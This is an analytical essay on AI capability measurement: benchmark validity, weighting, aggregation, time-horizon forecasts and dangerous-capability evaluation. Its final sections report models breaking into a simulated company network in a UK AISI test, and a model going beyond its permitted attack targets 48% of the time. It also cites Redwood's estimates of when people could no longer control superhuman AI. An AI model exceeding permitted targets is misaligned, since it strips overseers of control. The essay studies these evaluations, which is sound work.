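| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but a single total doesn't show how uneven the profile is. GPT-5 would score 90% on the first four abilities alone and 35% on the other six. Its distance from the standard is therefore 10 points on the first four, 65 on the other six and 43 on all ten. The total also lets high scores on some abilities make up for a zero on another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes this use of the arithmetic mean and proposes a different measure. If Hendrycks and colleagues had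 multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, both models would have scored zero, because neither can store long-term memories.

It is also unclear whether these ten abilities are the right divisions for machines. Psychologists found them by studying how people differ. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort language models' scores into similar human categories, but according to Kearns they couldn't get an acceptable fit. A score of 100% on this scale represents the performance of a well-educated adult, not the best possible performance.

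*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) separates generality from capability. It defines generality as doing well on all kinds of tasks up to some level of difficulty, since no system with limited resources can succeed at everything. Suppose a test has ten tasks at each of ten levels of difficulty. System A solves every task on levels 1 to 5 and none above, while system B solves five tasks on every level. Both solve 50 tasks, so they are equally capable, but A is more general. B fails some of the easiest tasks and solves some of the hardest, as a specialist would.

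Unlike g, these two measures don't depend on a population, so an evaluator could apply them to a single system, but only by knowing how difficult each task is. If the evaluator estimates difficulty from how often other models fail, the measures depend on a population again. Estimating it from how long people take assumes that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines.

### What the factor says about models trained differently

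A common factor among today's models describes a group of very similar systems. Krakauer notes that nearly all of them use the same basic architecture and learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that their developers aim at the same benchmarks. A system trained differently may not follow the pattern. AlphaGo, for example, played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field.

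In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that solving IQ-test puzzles correlates, at best, with some other abilities in humans, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a machine has those abilities. The same applies to benchmarks. If existing models that program well are also good at maths, that is a reasonable basis for predicting the maths ability of the next model from the same developers, but a poor one for predicting that of a model trained only on code.

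The arrival of reasoning models was a small test of what happens when training changes. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for those from the following six months, and 64% for later ones, when reasoning models appeared. The last group contains only four models, so this is weak evidence. One number may also leave out useful information about current models, since an index with four separate abilities predicts held-out scores better than an index with one.

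Epoch AI suggests checking whether the general factor predicts scores on a new benchmark that measures something unusual. If it did, the deep world would look more likely. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

Even a perfect result on that test would leave a gap in the evidence, because factor analysis works on differences between models and can't detect an ability that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for storing long-term memories. If every model in a study did the same, the memory scores wouldn't vary, and a single factor could account for all the differences among the models even though they all remained far from the optimum in memory. Factor analysis could detect the missing dimension only after somebody built a model that could store long-term memories.

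## Which tasks count, and for how much

A missing ability such as long-term memory lowers a system's overall score only if the evaluator included tasks that need it. Choosing tasks is part of choosing the weights, because leaving a task out gives it a weight of zero.

Pollsters estimate how a country will vote by picking 1,000 people at random from a list of voters. If 60% of them support a party, its support among all voters is probably within 3 points of that. A model that answers 600 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly also scores 60%, but the same margin of error applies only if the questions are a random sample from some larger set, and for most benchmarks nobody has specified that set.

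### Samples without a population

In 2021 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues criticised researchers for treating benchmarks such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, as measures of general ability. They compared such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but has a door marked "everything else" that leads outside. More than 100 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet's standard version are dog breeds, so dogs get over a tenth of the weight in its average score, although nobody decided that recognising dogs was that large a part of vision.

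Benchmarks for language models have similar weaknesses. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 of them for construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About a fifth did not define the ability they tested, and experts disagree about nearly half of the definitions in the rest. These percentages are rough because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

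A convenient source can also subtly distort a test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school maths competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score may not predict how well the model handles awkward ones.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether the benchmarks measure the concepts they are labeled with. If the labels were right, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. That could reflect a strong general factor, which the analysis didn't remove. More worryingly, among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept.

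One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is meant to measure social bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Ranking models by their BBQ accuracy gives an order closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

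### The argument for a theory of capability

Adding more questions doesn't solve these problems. Jo and Wilson explain why with an extension of classical test theory, which treats a score as a true value plus random error. They add a term for the way a question is worded:

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the observed score on question $i$, $\theta_i$ is how well the model does on that question over all natural phrasings, $s(x_i)$ is the effect of the wording $x_i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is luck. Capability is the average of $\theta_i$ over the population of questions. Luck cancels out as the number of questions grows. Wording effects cancel out only if the evaluator samples many natural phrasings. Most benchmarks have one phrasing per question, and the same few people usually write them all.

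Suppose a model's true average is 70%, and the authors' style lowers its expected score on every question by 5 points. A benchmark with 100 questions would give about 65%, with a margin of error of 9 points. Using 10,000 questions would reduce the margin of error to 1 point, but the estimate would still be about 5 points too low.

Jo and Wilson tested seven small open-weight models on eight tasks with 20 phrasings of each question. Scores on the original wording differed from the average over all phrasings by up to 15 points, and were higher for some models and lower for others. On one task, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one with the original wording but lost to it on the average over all phrasings. The differences were generally smaller for two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, so wording may matter less for today's leading systems.

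The same argument applies to the choice of questions. Jo and Wilson generously assume that a benchmark's designers draw questions independently from an "implicitly defined" population. If nobody has defined the population, the average over it has no definite value, even with perfect wording.

Jo and Wilson's remedy is an evaluation card on which evaluators state what a higher score should mean, which skills the tasks involve, which sources of variation they averaged over, and whether the results hold under other theories of capability. One objection is that developers mainly use benchmarks to find out quickly whether a change to a model helped, and a simple average is good enough for that. Jo and Wilson accept this use. But people often reuse the same averages to make claims about general progress, and a claim about distance from the optimum is even stronger.

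### How selection changes the score

Evaluators often choose a task because a computer can grade it. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% at least partly used exact matching, which compares an answer with a fixed key, and 13.0% used human ratings. Even Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that needed human graders so they could score everything automatically.

This probably makes AI look closer to the optimum than it is. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. When they tested whether leading agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is good evidence of a gap, but showing that the gap is growing would take repeated tests, which Kapoor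 and colleagues plan to run. Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees also suggests that automatic tests miss something.

Suppose a computer can check the answers to 40% of the tasks in a job, and a model completes 90% of those tasks and 30% of the others. A benchmark of only the checkable tasks would put the model 10 percentage points from full completion, but over the whole job it would be 46 points away.

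Evaluators also prefer tasks that current models partly fail, which has the opposite effect, as it did in OWE-Bench. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the top three models listed for a new robotics test scored between 75 and 79, and the company was already adding harder tasks.

Filtering tasks this way can also be unfair to the model used as the filter. Suppose models A and B each solve 80 of 100 tasks, and their failures are unrelated. B then solves about 16 of the 20 tasks that A fails. If the evaluator keeps only those 20, A scores 0% and B about 80%, although they did equally well on the original set.

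Developers train their models for the kinds of tasks that evaluators use. They can do this without seeing the test questions, for example by training on many similar ones. Performance then improves faster on the benchmark than on the wider range of work it was supposed to represent.

Popularity is another informal weight. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks for language and vision. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. Many of the rest had little influence on how people judged progress, whatever they tested.

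Developers also decide which results to advertise. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, although it includes a score of 72.6% on a test of computer use. According to an EconoTimes report of October 2026, OpenAI reported no result for the model on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work. A reader of the announcement would probably think the model was closer to the top than would a reader of results from a newly built benchmark.

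### When tasks vote on models

Even with a fixed list of tasks, an evaluator has to combine the results. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores, while others use only each task's ranking of the models and count how often one model beats another.

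In the following example, three models take three tasks and the evaluator averages the scores.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 55 | 65.0 |
| Model C | 60 | 50 | 60 | 56.7 |

A ranks first. Suppose task 1 consists of yes-or-no questions, and someone replaces half of its answer key with coin flips. All three models get about 50% on the spoiled half, so they now score 70, 60 and 55 on the task. Their order on every task is unchanged, but A's average is now 60 and B's is 61.7, which puts B first. This noise has the same effect on the ranking as halving the task's weight.

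Counting wins has a different weakness, which is that adding new models can change the order of the existing ones. With the original scores, B wins four of its six comparisons with the other two models, A wins three and C wins two, so B is first. Then a developer releases two models that score 80 and 75 on task 1, below A but above B, and 45 or less on the other two tasks, below all three older models. A now wins nine of its twelve comparisons and B wins eight. A therefore ranks above B, although neither model's scores have changed and neither new model is a serious competitor.

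Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that this weakness is hard to avoid. If a method uses only the tasks' rankings, works for every possible pattern of rankings, ignores irrelevant models, and ranks a model above any other that it beats on every task, then a single task dictates the result. Real tasks don't disagree in every possible way, however, and *Beyond Arrow* (2026) examines when an evaluator can combine their rankings consistently.

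If all the tasks ranked the models in the same order, neither change in the example could have altered the result. Zhang and Hardt found that the more a benchmark's tasks disagree, the more an irrelevant change can alter its ranking. For seven benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between disagreement and sensitivity to irrelevant changes was 0.96 or 0.77, depending on how they measured sensitivity. For eleven that count wins, it was 0.61 or 0.50. A benchmark that covers many kinds of work is therefore likely to have a ranking that irrelevant changes can easily alter.

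The fragility is a worst case, because Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive changes and allowed noise to replace up to 99% of a task's answers. Replacing that many answers almost removes the task, so an evaluator with a good reason for the task's weight could object that the change is not irrelevant. The result is most damaging for evaluators who have no such reason.

Irrelevant models can affect a ranking based on counting wins, but that method is also the hardest to cheat. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to rank it first overall, assuming that the training could put it at the top of each chosen task. On the 24 tasks of Big-Bench Hard, the typical model would need training on 13 if the evaluator averaged scores and 22 if the evaluator counted wins. On MMLU's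 57 subjects, the figures were 16 and 44.5. Averaging lets a very high score on one task make up for poor scores elsewhere, whereas a count of wins gives that score no more credit than a narrow victory.

### Weights for different purposes

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) calls the usual equal weighting an unspoken utilitarian principle, because it adds up results across tasks as a utilitarian adds up happiness across people. The table compares equal weights with four alternatives.

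| Weights | Suitable purpose | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A simple summary of a fixed list | Splitting a task in two doubles its weight |
| Difficulty | Telling strong models apart | Easy but important tasks hardly count |
| Economic value | Estimating effects on paid work | Unpaid work counts for nothing |
| Frequency of use | Describing what users experience now | People rarely ask for what models do badly |
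| Harm | Deciding on safeguards | The most harmful tasks are hard to test safely |

*GDPval* is the best-documented attempt to choose tasks by economic value. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, they chose up to five occupations with the highest total wages, as long as at least 60% of the work was digital. That produced 44 occupations, whose workers earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a set of slides. This comes much closer to a defined population of tasks than most benchmarks do.

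The benchmark still doesn't weight its tasks by value. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated a dollar value for each task by multiplying the time it takes by the median wage, so a seven-hour task at $50 an hour would be worth $350. But their main results come from 220 equally weighted tasks, five for each occupation. An occupation that earns $200 billion a year therefore counts as much as one that earns $20 billion.

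In autumn 2025, experts compared work by seven models with work by human professionals, without knowing which was which. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time, the highest score of the seven. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published at about the same time, tests agents on 240 freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video games. The best agent produced work judged acceptable to a reasonable client on only 2.5% of them.

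Two tests of economically valuable work gave scores of 47.6% and 2.5% in the same season, though both scores are more than a year old and AI agents have improved enormously since. The tasks differed in kind as well as subject. GDPval's instructions supply all the background each task needs, and it leaves out work that requires proprietary software or communication with other people. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less background.

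Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject GDPval's choice of sectors in a newer benchmark, *GDPx*. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields in which very capable models are worth their price, so they test fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leave out government, property and insurance. The best model scored 12% in early November 2026. GDPx is better for following the most advanced uses of AI, and GDPval is better for learning about office work in general. But the weights in GDPx depend on a forecast of where AI will make money, which could be wrong.

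The choice of tasks currently decides which model comes first. Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks in one index, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although it called the model bad at software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a similar split between earlier versions of the two models. GPT-6 Astra is 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the full ECI but 3 points behind on a version limited to software engineering.

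### Does a stated purpose rescue the overall gap?

A good defence of weighted scores is that people already accept them in measures of inflation. Suppose rents rise by 10% and food prices by 2%. Prices have then risen by 6.8% for a household that spends 60% of its money on rent and 40% on food, but by 4.4% for one that spends 30% on rent and 70% on food. People still treat inflation as meaningful, and statisticians state whose spending they are measuring and publish the weights.

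Such an index doesn't need to measure a single general ability to be useful, either. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which adds up marks for five signs in newborn babies, including heart rate and breathing. These signs need not rise and fall together, but the total still helps doctors decide which babies need attention.

The defence works for the weights, because an insurance company that weights tasks by what it spends on them has a better reason than convenience, and another company can choose different weights without contradicting it. But statisticians computing a price index can look up both this year's prices and last year's, while measuring a gap to the optimum requires the best possible score, which usually nobody knows, even when the purpose of the evaluation is clear.

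GDPval has this limitation. A score of 100% would mean that the graders never preferred the professional's work, but much better work could still be possible. Patwardhan and colleagues say their measure has no "upper limit" because they can replace the human professionals with stronger and stronger models to compare against. Each replacement would lower a system's score even if its work stayed the same.

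An overall gap makes sense when every task is pass or fail and someone has already completed it under the same limits. Suppose a company paid freelancers $100,000 for 200 jobs last year. Given the same information, tools and deadlines, an AI system meets the company's standard on jobs that cost $70,000. The freelancers completed every job, so the best possible result is $100,000 and the gap is $30,000. The gap is measured in dollars, and each job is weighted by what the company paid for it.

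This gap measures how much of last year's work the company would still have to buy from people. It doesn't measure how much better the work could be, because a brilliant design and an acceptable one both count as a pass. It also covers only jobs that the company thought of buying and that people could do, so it leaves out whatever a more capable system might make possible.

Economic weights also change as AI improves. Suppose a company spends $500 a year on each of two jobs, and a new system can do the first for $5 but can't do the second at all. With last year's spending as the weights, the system is 50% short of doing everything. With this year's spending, the second job accounts for $500 of $505, so the same system is 99% short. The measured gap could therefore grow for companies that rely on AI, because AI has made the tasks it can do much cheaper.

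## How the choice of tasks and scale changes forecasts of dangerous capability

Weighting tasks by their cost to a company shows little about danger. Weighting them by possible harm is better but can still mislead, because an attack usually needs several steps to succeed in sequence, and an average counts each success even if the other steps fail.

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 100 tasks, five of which are the steps of an attack. The model's success rate on each of those five then rises from 50% to 90%, while its success rates on the other 95 stay the same. The average rises by only 2 points. But if the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing the whole attack rises from $0.5^5$, about 3%, to $0.9^5$, about 59%.

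Averaging only the five steps wouldn't solve the problem. Their average would rise from 50% to 90%, less than double, while the chance of a complete attack would grow nineteenfold. An average over all 100 tasks can also exaggerate the danger. If the other 95 tasks each improved by 20 points and the five steps didn't improve, the average would rise by 19 points, but the attack would be no more likely to work.

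One weak step can make a multi-step attack fail most of the time. If a model succeeds at each of four steps 99% of the time and at the fifth 5% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the attack in about 5% of attempts. Raising the fifth step to 90% brings that to 86%, but raises the average score on a benchmark of 100 equally weighted tasks that includes these five steps by less than a point.

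A 3% chance of success isn't reassuring either if an attacker can keep trying, because fifty independent attempts would give about an 80% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't fully independent, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help only with the mixed third, so an evaluator who knows only the overall success rate can't tell how much an attacker would gain by trying repeatedly.

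### Sudden gains and strict scoring

Tasks that chain many steps together also make steady progress look sudden. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire abruptly. The next year, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. If only a perfect ten-token answer counts, raising the success rate on each token from 80% to 98% lifts the score from 11% to 82%.

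When Schaeffer's team scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, most of the sudden improvement became gradual. In a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps in ability occurred under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. The team also made ordinary image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by scoring them strictly.

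Later work supports this only in part. For example, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found some thresholds that remained even with smoother scores. Schaeffer and other colleagues reported in 2024 that multiple-choice results are hard to forecast because they also depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers. However, OpenAI used models trained with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict its results on a set of programming problems.

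Sudden gains in dangerous capability can be real. An attack that fails at the last of five steps has failed, so strict scoring is the right way to measure the danger, but smoother scores help forecast it. If the success rate on each step rose from 50% to 60%, 70% and 80%, the chance of completing the whole attack would rise from 3% to 8%, 17% and 33%. An evaluator who saw the step rates could easily forecast 90% per step at the next level, and therefore 59% for the whole attack, but only if they knew the steps in advance.

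### Four abilities and nine groups of people

Measuring several abilities separately reveals more than an average does. In late summer 2026, researchers published an alternative to the ECI that scores each model on four abilities. They also placed nine groups of people on the same scales, from average humans to committees of experts. A single scale doesn't suit both people and machines. Three volunteers got almost every question right on a simple visual test that is hard for AI, while skilled people from other fields scored 22% on a set of hard science questions, slightly worse than guessing. Many models do better on the science questions than on the visual test.

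The expected score of test-taker $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$c_b + (1-c_b)\,\sigma\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\Bigr)$$

where $\theta_{mk}$ is the test-taker's level on ability $k$, $a_{bk}$ is how much the benchmark draws on that ability, $d_b$ is the difficulty and $c_b$ is the score from guessing. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most. For example, "agentic capabilities" depends mainly on long tasks such as freelance projects and software engineering.

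Only 6% of the possible scores exist, an average of about six per test-taker. The data alone weren't enough to determine a single set of abilities, so the researchers added two assumptions: experts must be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and each new model in a family probably improves on the last.

The four-ability index predicted held-out scores much better than a single ability did, by about 1,000 units of log-likelihood (standard error 33). Most of this improvement came from the extra abilities, since removing the two assumptions from the four-ability index lowered the log-likelihood by only about 107 units.

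The researchers fitted the index ten times. Six runs gave very similar results, while the other four placed some of the human groups differently. The table shows what each set of runs implies.

| Ability | Six runs | Four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | Past average people; domain experts in spring 2027; top performers by mid-2028 | Still below average people |
| Scientific knowledge | Past every human group | Almost unchanged |
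| Long tasks as an agent | Level with skilled generalists in late summer 2026; past committees of experts by mid-2027 | Past every human group soon |
| Older question-answering tests | No forecast | No forecast |

Both sets of runs describe the scores equally well. The number of runs that reach a solution partly depends on where the calculations start, so six out of ten runs does not mean a 60% probability. The same data therefore give two dates for when AI agents will outperform a committee of experts, depending on where the few human measurements put that committee.

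Comparing models with humans on science benchmarks may reveal little about danger. One of the main science benchmarks is a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons. On the chemistry part, the best model scored 81% and PhD chemists scored 43%. Every model since 2023 ranks above the human groups in science, yet the 2023 models were plainly not better scientists than PhDs. The researchers think the benchmarks mostly reward broad recall.

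The equation also adds the four abilities together, which poorly describes an attack that needs several of them at once. The researchers tried multiplying them instead, but the calculation did not converge.

### From 27 hours to a working month

Many forecasts use METR's time horizon instead of an index. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

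The time needed to get from a horizon $h$ to the working-month milestone of 167 hours, if each doubling takes $d$ months, is

$$d \times \log_2(167/h)$$

Reaching the target from 27 hours takes 2.6 doublings. The table shows how many months that would take from November 2026, both at METR's latest pace and at the seven-month doubling time METR found for 2019 to early 2025.

| Current horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
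|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 9.5 | 18 |
| 2.7 hours | 21 | 42 |
| 16 minutes | 33 | 65 |

The forecast dates range from September 2027 to spring 2032. In a field where horizons are ten times shorter, a model reaches the milestone 12 months later at the current pace and 23 months later at the slower pace.

The estimated pace depends on the period and the tasks. METR estimated the leading horizon at about one hour in March 2025. Growth from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months, which would put the milestone 11 months away instead of 9.5. Progress may have sped up during that period, or the new tasks may give lower horizons than the old ones would have.

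Errors in the horizons themselves matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift the forecast date by only about four months. ErnestScribbler warns that a bias that grows with task length, such as one from testing stronger people on harder tasks, could change the doubling time.

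Progress may also look faster on some parts of the scale than others. Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measured the trend over the easier range would overestimate later progress.

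The assumed shape of the trend matters most for distant milestones. Twelve more doublings would bring the horizon to about 55 working years. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, all twelve would take 43 months at a constant pace, 77 months if each takes 10% longer than the one before, and 26 months if each takes 10% less. In the last case, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months. METR (2026) points out that a similar assumption in one well-known forecasting model can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

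A 50% success rate may also be the wrong level for judging danger, because an attacker might need to complete a project only once. METR's usual curve implies that a model with a 27-hour horizon, meaning it completes half of 27-hour tasks, would complete about 17% of month-long (167-hour) tasks. Toby Ord has proposed a different curve, in which a model has the same chance of failing in each hour of work. His curve agrees with METR's at 27 hours but implies that the model would complete only 1.4% of the month-long tasks.

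Some jobs are worth handing to AI only if it almost never fails. To measure a time horizon at 99% reliability, METR would need about 300 very different tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them flawed, and nobody has a test that large.

### Horizons in different kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used nine existing benchmarks to estimate time horizons outside METR's own tasks. Horizons for science questions, maths contests and programming were 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put that skill about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months to double.

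Over long periods, the growth rate matters more than the starting point. A skill with a 2.7-hour horizon reaches a horizon of one working month in 21 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, but takes almost ten years if it doubles every 20 months. METR had only one clear case of a skill with very short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such skills usually catch up.

Some of the lag in computer use may have come from a single weak step. OSWorld, a paper introducing a computer-use benchmark, reports that 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. For a model that fails 80% of its tasks, better clicking alone could in principle raise the success rate from 20% to 80%, if nothing else went wrong. These comparisons date from early 2025, and leading models have since become much better at using computers, but they still illustrate how fixing one weakness can suddenly close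 a gap that looked like two years of general progress.

Task length doesn't always predict difficulty. In tests of video understanding, models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones, and on freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no clear relation to model success. METR advises against calculating horizons in such cases. It also listed tests of dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology as future work, so none of the nine benchmarks directly measured the skills that matter most for the worst outcomes.

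Work inside AI companies may lag as well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from ECI scores with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of rapid AI progress, are more than 110 times both companies' figures. At the current pace of doubling, a factor of 33 is 18 months of progress. The lag may also be growing, since Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

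Naam is right that a horizon measured on benchmarks is a poor guide to ordinary research work, which depends on knowledge of a project and often has no clear test of success. But dangerous tasks may not resemble research. Breaking into a computer network, for instance, has a clear goal and gives rapid feedback, much like the tasks on which models do best.

### Forecasts beyond the best human

Human groups can't serve as milestones once a system has passed all of them. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which its author calls speculative, considers the year after AI takes over all AI research at a company. It assumes that better algorithms during that year have the same effect as a millionfold increase in computing power, and compares two ways of describing how much better the AIs doing the research would become.

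On one scale, each tenfold increase in effective computing power improves a researcher's rank twentyfold, for example from 200th best to 10th best. An AI that started as about the 10th-best researcher in the world would end up comparable to the best researcher across ten million Earths. On the other scale, each tenfold increase adds 1.2 standard deviations of ability, and the same AI would end up about 11 standard deviations above the median researcher. If ability follows a bell curve in a field of two million people, finding anyone that good would take more than $10^{21}$ Earths.

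The two forecasts start from the same system and assume the same increase in computing power. Redwood Research generally prefers standard deviations but thinks ranks may describe progress better near the top of the human range. The evidence for about one standard deviation per tenfold increase comes mostly from a few exams and contests, including the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. No human results exist to check the scale at 11 standard deviations, and Redwood notes that human biology would impose a limit long before that.

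The difference could affect safety decisions. Redwood thinks people might barely be able to control systems four standard deviations above the best humans if the systems were few and slow. It expects people to be unable to control larger, faster groups of systems six standard deviations above. A forecaster who used ranks could not directly tell which of these two levels a system was closer to.

### The Zero Energy test

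A recent security test gives an idea of how suddenly a dangerous capability can appear. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to break into a small, weakly defended simulated network run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then built harder networks with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results on the hardest, a simulated company network with stronger security and no planted way in.

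GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished. A fault in the test equipment, unrelated to the model, stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

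The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Extra access lets a model skip some of the steps in a chain, but this helps a very reliable model less. In the five-step example, skipping one step doubles the chance of success from 3% to 6% when each step succeeds half the time, but only raises it from 59% to 66% when each succeeds 90% of the time.

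Twelve successes in 12 runs also leave some uncertainty, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

Overall measures changed much less. On OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the computer-use benchmark, OpenAI reports a rise from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. By late November, the highest ECI score was 11 points above GPT-5.5 Pro's. GPT-5.6 Sol came out between GPT-5.5 Pro and the Astra models, so the ECI gap between Sol and its successors is probably at most 11 points.

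An 11-point gain on the ECI could still produce a large jump on a long chain of steps. Suppose an attack has 30 steps, and the chance of success on each follows the ECI's curve for the ARC-AGI puzzles. If a model starts with a 90% chance on each step, gaining 11 ECI points raises this to 98.9%, and its chance of completing the whole attack rises from 4% to 72%. A smooth rise in general capability is therefore compatible with a sudden change in what a model can do to a real network.

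It probably isn't the whole explanation, because a model with a 72% chance of completing each step would succeed 12 times in a row only about 2% of the time. Cyber skills may have improved faster than the average skill, or the models may be able to recover when a step fails. More detailed scores would help decide between these explanations. Forecasters would also benefit from knowing how far GPT-5.6 Sol usually got, since failing at the last step and failing at the first both score zero.

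### Overall indices in decisions about risk

OpenAI bases its main risk decisions on specific tests. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In biology, it uses one set of tests for the "High" threshold and another for the more serious "Critical" threshold. A model can therefore reach a threshold in cybersecurity without reaching one in biology, whatever its overall score. AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both Astra models.

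These thresholds concern what a model can do, but danger also depends on what it tends to do. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the targets they had permission to attack. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A capability index would show only that GPT-6 Astra is more capable, not that it broke the rules less often or whether it would also behave well outside the test.

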